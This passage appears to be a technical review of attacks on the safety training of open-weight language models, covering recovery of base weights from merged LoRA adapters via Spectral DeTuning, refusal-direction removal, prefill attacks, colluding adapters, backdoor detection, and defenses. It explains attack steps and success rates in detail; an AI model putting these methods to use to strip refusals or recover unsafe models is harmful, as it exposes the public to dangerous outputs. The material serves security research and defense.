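In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were "healthy", trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. Paul reversed the pairs, so eight of these favored harmful answers and six favored unhelpful ones. Ten came from a calculation on the model's activations, without training, and four were left over from a pilot study.

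A simple classifier then looked at the size, shape and direction of each update, without running the model. It separated healthy adapters from the rest perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The classifier may have achieved that result by recognizing the training method, since the healthy adapters and the DPO adapters were trained with different methods. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful DPO adapters is more convincing because only the data differed. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set contained just five adapters.

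Paul also tested the adapters on 330 harmful instructions. Models with the harmful DPO adapters complied with 26.6% of them on average, against 11.2% for models with healthy adapters. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Most of this correlation came from the gap between the two groups, because nearly every score was close to 0 or 1.

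The classifier, trained on DPO and healthy adapters, failed completely on calculated adapters, which were made with a method it hadn't seen. It rated every calculated adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The calculated adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so this isn't a clean test of whether the approach transfers. Still, screening adapters this way will probably miss those made with unfamiliar methods.

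Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs no examples of bad adapters. It takes the 20 strongest directions of the weight difference in each of two matrices per layer, then records how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction. It flags any conversation that falls outside the usual range. In eight of nine setups with backdoored models, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the completions that used the backdoor, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. It flagged fewer than 1% of harmless completions.

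The method was also tested on three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge or harmful behavior. It detected 36% to 95% of requests on the removed subjects. Altering activations along the same directions restored 77% of one model's original score on hazardous biology questions and 39% of its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions.

This is a weak level 1 attack. Finding the directions takes only the two sets of weights, but using them requires running the model, which belongs to level 3. More importantly, anyone who can compute the difference already has the original model, and with it 100% of the original's score.

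The method is more useful for learning about a developer's training. In Qwen 2.5, Zhong and Raghunathan found 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the absence of a direction is weak evidence that a topic was absent from training, since political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data and no direction matched it.

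Other methods extract more from the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights when the attacker holds more. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) used gradients to search public text for passages that would push the base weights toward the fine-tuned ones. When the target was a model that sorts news articles by topic, a new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data of two small models. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. A developer who publishes both the base and the fine-tuned model should therefore not assume that the fine-tuning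 data is private.

### Is there a separate "safety part"?

If safety fine-tuning changed a distinct set of directions, an attacker could try to delete those directions from a merged model without changing anything else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one.

They first found the strongest directions in the difference between each safety-trained model and its base. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. They report that both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with randomly chosen ones.

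The difference between keeping the strongest directions and keeping random ones could be small, though. Full harmful training raised the harmfulness of Llama 3.2 1B from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the strongest three quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66, and keeping a random three quarters gave about 3.55. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the two random controls scored slightly higher than the strongest directions.

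In a second experiment, they mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the strongest safety directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy at mathematics. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped, and found that the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own directions, the safety and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since one undoes the other.

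This is compatible with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that a rank-1 adapter is enough to teach refusal, because an update can use very few directions even if those directions also affect behavior unrelated to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues' result also concerns whole sets of directions, and their measure of overlap could miss a single direction in the activations that matters for refusals.

The result suggests that a level 1 attacker who cut out a guessed "safety part" would damage the model's other abilities. Subtracting the exact adapter avoids this damage because it restores the whole base model.

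### What a developer can do

The obvious precaution is to merge the safety adapter, but this only helps if the base weights stay secret.

A developer with a secret base model should also be careful about publishing more than one model made from it, because several models with merged adapters can reveal base weights that a single one would not.

Developers can also use full fine-tuning for safety instead of LoRA. The update can then be any matrix, so the attacker can't assume that it has low rank. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full safety fine-tuning produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of an update. Horwitz and colleagues think that fully fine-tuned models are probably the hardest to reverse. The drawback is that full fine-tuning reduced reasoning ability,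 which LoRA avoided, although LoRA lost this advantage when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on an ordinary instruction-following model.

The developer can also filter hazardous material out of the base model's original training data, which makes the base model less worth recovering. Filtering is the only one of these measures that still helps if the base weights leak, or that does much against an attacker who ignores the base model and retrains the released one.

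## An attacker with many adapters of the same model

One merged matrix W' fits infinitely many base matrices W. More models made from the same base can narrow these down, because the attacker can look for the one matrix that differs from each merged matrix by a low-rank change.

Spectral DeTuning, Horwitz and colleagues' method, runs this search separately for each matrix that fine-tuning changed. Those matrices are easy to find because the others are identical in every model.

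### How Spectral DeTuning works

Suppose the attacker has n merged matrices, W'₁ to W'ₙ. The method looks for a shared matrix W and updates M₁ to Mₙ that minimize

Σᵢ ‖W'ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with rank Mᵢ ≤ r

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries, so the total is zero when the guesses reproduce all the merged matrices exactly. Without the limit on rank, any W could give a total of zero, because each Mᵢ could equal the difference between its merged matrix and W.

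No formula gives all n + 1 matrices at once. But if the attacker already knew W, finding the updates would be easy, and the reverse is also true. The method therefore alternates:

1. Start with the average of the merged matrices as the guess for W.
2. Keep W fixed. The best Mᵢ consists of the r strongest pieces of W'ᵢ − W, which the singular value decomposition provides.
3. Keep the updates fixed. The best W is the average of the matrices W'ᵢ − Mᵢ.
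4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

For example, let the base be a 3 × 3 matrix of zeros, and let each of three models add a single 1 at a different place on the diagonal, so r = 1. The average has 1/3 in each diagonal place. Subtracting it from the first model leaves 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 on the diagonal, and the strongest piece is the 2/3. Subtracting that piece from the first model leaves 1/3 in one place. The other two models behave the same way, so the new average has 1/9 in each diagonal place. The next round gives 1/27, and the guess approaches the zero matrix. With twelve models of this kind, the error would shrink twelvefold in each round.

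Real updates overlap and vary in strength, so the search progresses less evenly. Horwitz and colleagues found that it could be slow and inaccurate when r was high. They improved it by allowing only rank-one updates at first and raising the rank limit whenever progress stalled. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of the layers reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less with this change, compared with under 40% without it.

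The procedure is also fast. A cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards recovered the weights of Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

### Two models are too few

Horwitz and colleagues report how many models they needed in their experiments, but they don't derive a minimum. The argument here and in the next subsection is not from their paper.

Subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels the base:

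W'₁ − W'₂ = M₁ − M₂

The attacker can calculate this difference but still has to split it into two updates. Suppose r = 1 and the difference has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Then M₁ could have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and M₂ could have rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). M₁ could also have rows (2, 1) and (2, 1), and M₂ rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). All four matrices have rank one and both pairs give the right difference, but the two pairs imply different bases.

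Two merged matrices mostly repeat the same information, so having more numbers than unknowns doesn't mean that two models are enough. With d = k = 4096 and r = 16, the two matrices contain 33,554,432 numbers, while W and the two updates together have only 17,038,848 unknowns.

An update's column space is the set of outputs it can produce, and its row space is the set of input directions it responds to. Spaces are independent if no nonzero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. If two rank-r updates have independent row spaces and independent column spaces, the possible ways to split their difference have 2r² free parameters. For r = 16, 512 numbers per matrix remain unknown, down from 130,816 with a single model.

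A second merged matrix also lets the attacker work out where W is still uncertain. The attacker can't tell from one merged matrix which inputs the update leaves unchanged, but can look for inputs on which two merged matrices give the same output. Independent updates give matching outputs only where both have zero effect, so the attacker can identify 4,064 dimensions on which W is known exactly.

### Three are enough in theory

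Three models determine W completely if the attacker knows r, each update has rank exactly r, the three row spaces are independent, and the three column spaces are independent. Independence requires 3r to be no larger than either d or k. With r = 16, 3r is 48, far below the dimension of 4096.

To see why, suppose a rival base W* also fits. Then each Nᵢ = W'ᵢ − W* has rank at most r.

1. N₁ − N₂ equals M₁ − M₂, which has rank 2r because the updates are independent. Two matrices of rank at most r can only have a difference of rank 2r if every output of N₁ is also an output of that difference. So every output of N₁ is a sum of an output of M₁ and an output of M₂.
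2. By the same reasoning with the third model, every output of N₁ is also a sum of an output of M₁ and an output of M₃.
3. Since the column spaces are independent, only outputs of M₁ meet both descriptions. N₁ therefore produces nothing but outputs of M₁, and N₂ nothing but outputs of M₂.
4. Both N₁ − M₁ and N₂ − M₂ equal W − W*. So every output of W − W* belongs to the column space of M₁ and also to that of M₂. These spaces have only zero in common, which means W* = W.

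The earlier example shows this if we enlarge its matrices to 3 × 3 and add a third model whose update is a single 1 in the bottom right corner. The false M₁ now has rows (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). If it were right, the third update would have rows (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). That matrix has rank three, so the attacker can reject the false M₁.

The proof assumes exact numbers and concerns only what three models reveal. A particular search may still fail to find the answer.

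### Estimating the rank

Spectral DeTuning requires the adapter rank r, which may differ between models. The attacker can work out the ranks from the same pairwise differences. The rank of W'ᵢ − W'ⱼ is at most rᵢ + rⱼ, so each pair of models gives one inequality. Horwitz and colleagues choose the ranks that satisfy every inequality with the smallest total.

Suppose the pairwise differences between three models have ranks 40, 72 and 96. If the updates are independent, r₁ + r₂ = 40, r₁ + r₃ = 72 and r₂ + r₃ = 96, so the ranks of the updates are 8, 32 and 64. With only the first two models, the attacker would know that the ranks add up to 40 but not whether they are 8 and 32 or 20 and 20.

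The method found the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations that Horwitz and colleagues tried. When they added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on version 1.5, the same subtraction let them identify and remove it, because its difference from each of the others had full rank. An attacker therefore doesn't need documentation to learn whether several releases share a base and differ only by adapters.

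### What the benchmark measured

Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark, LoWRA Bench, from three source models: a Vision Transformer that classifies images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mistral-7B. They gathered 15 fine-tuned versions of each, except for Mistral, where they made two sets of 15, one after supervised training on example conversations and another after preference training with DPO. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a website where people share them, so the researchers did not control how those were trained.

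The main measure, weight error, is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference between the recovered and true base weights, calculated for each layer and then averaged over layers. A drop of 1 means a tenfold smaller squared error. The baselines for Spectral DeTuning are two simple guesses at the base weights, one fine-tuned model unchanged and the average of all the fine-tuned models.

| Source model | Versions used | One version unchanged | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
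|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference-trained | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Averaging barely helps because a handful of updates don't fully cancel each other out, and the remainder is large. Spectral DeTuning reduced the squared error by a factor of ten million to a trillion.

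Averaging logarithms can hide large errors in a few layers. In one Stable Diffusion run, the weight error was −17.6, but the plain mean squared error was 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ because a few layers had not converged. The recovered model still produced nearly the same images as the base.

Behavior is a better test of recovery than weight error. The recovered Mistral's answers were much closer to the base model's after both kinds of training, and for the preference-trained versions the log distance between answers fell from −3.1 to −14.7. Horwitz and colleagues warn against comparing weight errors between models, because the Mistral recovered from preference-trained versions had the lowest error of all but behaved like the base model only once they used eight versions.

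It is unclear why preference training needed fewer versions than supervised training. The preference-trained models were closer to the base model than the supervised ones, even though each started from a supervised model.

### Why three are rarely enough

If three models contain all the information, an attack needs eight or twelve only because its search fails with fewer. In one set of runs on the Vision Transformer with five versions, the weight error was −15.6 at rank 8 and −13.5 at rank 16, but only −4.8 at rank 32, hardly better than not attacking. The model's matrices have 768 rows and columns, so three independent rank-32 updates would fit easily. Unless those updates overlapped, the five versions contained enough information to recover the weights, but the search did not find them.

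The alternation never makes its total worse, but it can stop at a poor answer or approach a good one slowly. With more versions, each mistake has less effect on the average, as in the example with zeros. Horwitz and colleagues expect better methods to need fewer versions, so eight and twelve are the numbers for one algorithm from 2024, and a developer can't treat them as a safe limit.

Overlap between updates also makes the problem harder. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) compared LLaMA2-7B adapters trained on different tasks. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. When two adapters started from the same random A, their A matrices stayed very similar even on different tasks. When they started from different ones, their A matrices had little in common even on the same task. The B matrices overlapped more than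 these differently initialized A matrices did. When two column spaces nearly coincide, separating them magnifies small errors, even if they are technically independent.

Files also contain rounding errors, because developers often publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, while the typical change in the preference-trained Mistral was about 0.00001. Rounding would erase many changes of that size when the adapter is merged.

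This also affects behavior. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned checkpoints with copies whose adapters had been merged in bf16. The merged copies gave the same answers as the originals on 92.4% to 99.1% of 3,406 test prompts, and only three passed a near-equivalence test fixed in advance. One training method lost some of its effect after merging, which fits the idea that rounding erased a small, spread-out update.

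The tiny errors in the Mistral results suggest that the benchmark's merged weights kept more digits than bf16 does. Spectral DeTuning would presumably do worse on weights rounded to bf16. Rounding is still a poor defense, because wherever it erases an update completely, it leaves the base weight in the file.

### Adapters that share a matrix

An attacker cannot recover the base W from any number of versions if the developer trains them all with exactly the same A and changes only B. The merged matrices then have the form W + BᵢA. For any d × r matrix F, the base W + FA fits them just as well, with updates (Bᵢ − F)A that still have rank r or less. With d = 4096 and r = 16, F has 65,536 entries, so the attacker cannot determine 65,536 numbers per matrix, however many versions they have.

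Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense against their attack, but hoped a change to training might make it need an infeasible number of versions. Sharing A across the versions and freezing it does this in principle. Ordinary training from the same random start gives weaker protection, because A still changes slightly and those changes contain the missing information.

This argument is algebraic and still needs an experimental test. Freezing A also protects only the exact base weights. The attacker still learns from the differences between versions which input directions all the updates use, and anyone can still train the released model to stop refusing.

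### When every version contains the same safety update

A more common arrangement defeats the attack without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer first applies a safety update S to the base, then makes all the versions from the result:

W'ᵢ = W + S + Mᵢ

The matrix that all the versions share is now W + S, which is the safe model. Spectral DeTuning recovers this matrix, so the attacker gets a model that lacks each version's specialized training but still refuses.

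Raising the rank limit doesn't help. If the limit is high enough to allow S, then W becomes a possible answer, but so does W + S minus any other matrix of the same rank as S, so the attacker is no better off than with one merged model.

The attacker would also be unable to detect the problem from the search. In the benchmark, the total that the method minimizes had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error, so an attacker could use it to judge success. With a shared S, however, the total falls to zero at the wrong base.

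The protection requires the same matrix S in every version. Teaching every version the same behavior is not enough, as the supervised Mistral models show. Horwitz and colleagues trained all 15 for the same purpose, each on a random 80% of the same conversations, so any two shared about 80% of their examples. The attack still returned the original base. If training had added the same update to every model, the attack would have returned a model that had already learned from those conversations. The runs used different random seeds, which may explain why the updates differed. Ban and Ji found that adapters starting from different random A matrices learn the same task through different input directions.

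A developer who starts from the base model and repeats safety training for each version is therefore exposed to this attack. Doing the safety training once and building every version on top of the resulting model avoids the problem.

### Has anyone released such a family?

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues noted that developers were releasing families of related models, such as Llama 2 and the various Code Llama models, and that LoRA was becoming a common training method. They knew of no family in which developers had used LoRA for the safety training of several versions.

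They also argued, correctly, that attackers could find plenty of adapters on websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. But adapters made by the public are for models that are already public, because training an adapter requires the base model's weights, so an attacker gains nothing by recovering those weights. The Stable Diffusion experiment shows that the method works on adapters its inventors didn't make, but anyone could already download Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the base model is secret, its adapters have to come from the developer or from people the developer trusted with the weights.

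LoRA has since become more common in safety research. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) calls it a standard for safety alignment, and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends it over retraining all the weights. It is also still used for other purposes. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka (2026) lists BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that makes the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B better at coding and using tools. An attacker has no need to recover the base weights in this case because they are already public.

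*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that seems to be the closest case to the vulnerable form. Its developers trained an adapter during supervised fine-tuning, merged it into the base weights and published the result in bf16. An attacker with only this merged model is at level 1. The attack might apply if the developers later published a few more models made separately from the same unreleased base.

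As of December 2026, no one appears to have released a family of models of the kind that worried Horwitz and colleagues. Developers don't always disclose how they fine-tuned a model, so such a family could exist without being labeled as one. Anyone with two of its members could check by subtracting one model's weights from the other's and looking at the rank of the difference.

### A protection tested against the attack

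*LoREnc*, the scheme that keeps keys in a device's protected hardware, is one of the few protections that researchers have tested against Spectral DeTuning. It is designed for companies that want to put a valuable model on customers' phones without letting anyone copy and use it. It does not address whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The scheme splits each weight matrix into two parts, W = W̃ + L. L contains the strongest pieces of the matrix, usually four, and W̃ is the rest. Only W̃ goes onto the phone as the shared model. The scheme adds L to each adapter, then removes the strongest pieces of the combined adapter and keeps those as the key. An authorized phone recombines the parts while it runs the model.

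Removing four pieces from each matrix does a lot of damage. On a measure of how well images match their captions, Stable Diffusion scored 0.267 normally and 0.118 without the key. With the key, adapted models scored the same as they would have without the scheme. Perplexity rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3 when the strongest pieces were missing. Sana, a compact image generator, was less affected. It still produced recognizable dogs and airplanes with four pieces removed, and its images became meaningless only when 16 were removed.

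The weight error stayed high against Spectral DeTuning, however many adapters the attacker collected. Two simpler schemes, one with a random key and another with a key taken only from the adapter, failed the same test. The shared-update limit probably explains most of this. Everything the attacker can copy is missing nearly the same L, so the part the files share is close to W̃, which the attacker already has.

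The attack ran with its original settings, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts it to the scheme. Fine-tuning on 100,000 images did better, raising the damaged model's score from 0.118 to 0.231, still below the original model's score.

The scheme also depends on the keys staying secret inside the hardware. *LoREnc* explicitly excludes leaked keys from its threat model. An attacker who extracted the keys for several adapters could compute W + BₖAₖ for each one, which is the input Spectral DeTuning needs.

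For safety, the idea has limited use, since an ordinary open-weight release has to work without a key.

### Adapters that are harmless alone

Having many adapters matters in a different way when the attacker publishes them. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that look harmless individually but make a model unsafe when somebody loads a particular set of them together. Loading that set is enough to trigger the attack, whereas earlier attacks of this kind usually needed a trigger in the user's request or an adapter that was harmful by itself.

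This attacker does not belong at level 2. They may know the base weights and not want to recover anything. The person who combines the adapters is a victim, whereas someone who runs Spectral DeTuning wants the result.

Websites that host adapters won't catch this attack by checking each upload separately. Paul's classifier, for instance, examines one update at a time. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, because 1,000 adapters for the same model form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Testing the combined model just before use is more realistic, since the person loading the adapters knows which ones they chose.

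## An attacker with some data but no training

Spectral DeTuning needs only files and, when it works, recovers the base model. A level 3 attacker can instead target the released model directly. They run it on prompts of their choice and read its activations, but never train it. Unlike most customers of a hosted model, they can also change the activations while the model runs and write the beginning of its answer.

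### Which data helps, and why a little is enough

The most useful data is a set of requests the model refuses and a set it accepts. The attacker doesn't need harmful answers to the requests, and can run the model to find out which ones it refuses.

Small sets are enough because safety fine-tuning has already taught the model to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, and the attacker only has to measure the difference. Each request's subject and wording also affect the activations, but these effects largely cancel out in an average. If the requests are independent, an average over 32 varies about 18% as much as a single request, and an average over 128 about 9% as much. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used just 32 requests of each kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*.

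An attack called prefilling needs even less data, only the opening of an answer. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Refusals usually appear in the first few words, so if the attacker supplies a compliant beginning, the model may continue from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open-weight model it tested was vulnerable. For most of them, the success rate was nearly perfect when the attacker could try every type of opening in the study.

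Samples of the safety training set might also help, because they would show which subjects the developer covered, but attackers can do without them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the attacks worked even though the prompts came from public collections, not from the data used to build the defenses.

### The refusal direction

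At each layer, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each piece of text. The list can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension per number, and subtracting one position from another gives a direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that separated the two averages and that refusals depended on. When they removed every activation's component along that direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Removing the component is like erasing how far north a point is while keeping how far east it is. Adding the direction made the models refuse more, and one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga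 could be dangerous.

The experiments that removed and added the direction are better evidence than the difference between averages, because they changed the refusals. The difference alone could have been a side effect of the words in harmful requests.

An attacker can also make the change permanent with a rank-one edit to some of the weight matrices, a method practitioners call "abliteration". It needs no gradients, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computation costs under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-one adapters were enough to teach refusal, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a rank-one edit can remove it.

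On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edit raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. The rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to only 23% when the researchers kept its default system prompt, instructions that the model reads before each request. Without the system prompt, which an attacker can easily leave out, the edited model's rate was 80%.

The models kept nearly all their other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, whose subjects include misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

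Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also don't know what the direction represents. It may represent something like "harm" or "danger", which then leads the models to refuse.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more skilled. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, removed a refusal direction from small Qwen models and gave them legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code. The average score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, whereas training an adapter on security tasks raised it to 0.87. Removing the refusal direction also raised the share of out-of-scope misuse requests that the models complied with from 10% to 47%, though this result is rough because the test had only ten such requests.

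### One direction or several

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for "cones", which are sets of directions where every direction controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. These included responses to requests involving hate speech or crime, questions too vague to answer, and requests for things the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of them to the activations had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for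 missing information.

Removing directions gave a less uniform result. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

The leftover refusals hardly matter to an attacker who wants answers to harmful requests. Removing one direction can be enough for this attacker even when the model has several, and removing more isn't always more effective. When David and Gervais removed four directions at once, the models complied with misuse requests no more often than the original models did.

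### Newer models compared with their predecessors

Newer safety training might spread refusal more widely and make it harder to remove. The developer of one recent removal method has said that direction-based methods increasingly fail on the latest models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models, using several direction-based methods and the developer's own method. The developer's method fits a change to each weight matrix without assuming any direction. It is close to level 4 because it runs an optimization on individual matrices, though it never trains the model as a whole.

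Young then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based methods | After the fitted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
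| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals did not become uniformly harder to remove. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best, since the newer model resisted direction-based methods much better, but not the fitted method. Testing with a single method can be misleading. On Gemma-4-31B, one direction-based method left refusals intact, while the fitted method reduced them to 0.6%.

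Most of these differences are uncertain. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. When Young repeated the runs on the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points, and the 14.2-point difference for the fitted method disappeared. Only the OLMo increase stood out from this variation under both of Young's estimates of it. An automatic classifier labeled the refusals, and no person checked its labels on the edited models.

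How many refusals remained also depended on how hard Young tried. Of the four edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B in the study, the least restrictive still refused 14.0% of the requests, while a version someone else published refused 1.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is safe because one removal method failed on it.

### Two simple attacks on protected models

All these models had ordinary safety fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues attacked models with two further protections, TAR and SEAM. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Both were designed to resist an attacker who trains the model. Kuo and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction, supplied a fixed opening for the answer, or did both.

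They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as well as small Qwen and Gemma models. The harmful requests came from three benchmarks, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a language model judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Protection | No attack | Opening supplied | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
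| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise in success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, which is the range for removing the direction across all the protected models. Supplying an opening was usually much less effective, but against a small Qwen model with SEAM it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, more than removing the direction did. The two attacks could also reinforce each other. Against the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, removing the direction alone reached 41%, and both attacks together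 reached 80%.

The weak results for openings come from Kuo and colleagues, who used a single fixed opening. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports near-perfect rates for an attacker who can choose from many types of opening, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The "below 10%" starting point doesn't hold for TAR on HarmBench, where the success rate was 29% without any attack. For the same combination, the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another for what looks like the same attack. TAR did better than SEAM in most comparisons, but it's unclear by how much.

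The success rates for removing the direction are also for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. With one version, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but 8% on HarmBench. Ten well-chosen versions achieved, on average, 85% of the rate for all 96. Needing several versions is little trouble for someone working at home, but it matters to someone who wants to publish a single altered model.

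TAR lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being worse at answering questions of any kind.

Kuo and colleagues think both defenses fail because they suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge from pre-training in the model. So a defense against level 4 attacks can fail against a level 3 attack that its designers didn't consider.

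### Training against the removal of refusal

Kuo and colleagues propose a mitigation called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART repeatedly simulates removing the refusal direction and adjusts the model so that the edited version is worse at producing harmful answers.

On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. When the attacker also supplied the opening of the model's reply, the rates rose to 67% for ART alone, 68% with SEAM and 56% with TAR. With ART alone, the model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding ART to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

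In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ART alone lowered the success rate of direction removal by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together gave the best combined result in the paper, but the model was still far from safe, with success rates of 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning.

Other defenses try to mislead the attacker's measurements. In Young's summary of the literature, a defense that plants a decoy direction reduced an attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. But *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) notes that success rose back to 65% when attackers adapted and estimated the direction again. The 65% figure is the relevant one by Kerckhoffs's standard, which assumes the attacker knows how the defense works.

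### Wrong answers instead of refusals

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, proposes a defense that assumes the attacker will remove the model's refusals. It trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once they are gone. The released model should still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. After the attack, many of its answers contain a critical error, and nothing in the text marks which ones. Russinovich tested the defense on chemical and biological hazards, where acting on a wrong answer wastes time and money, so an unreliable source is much less useful.

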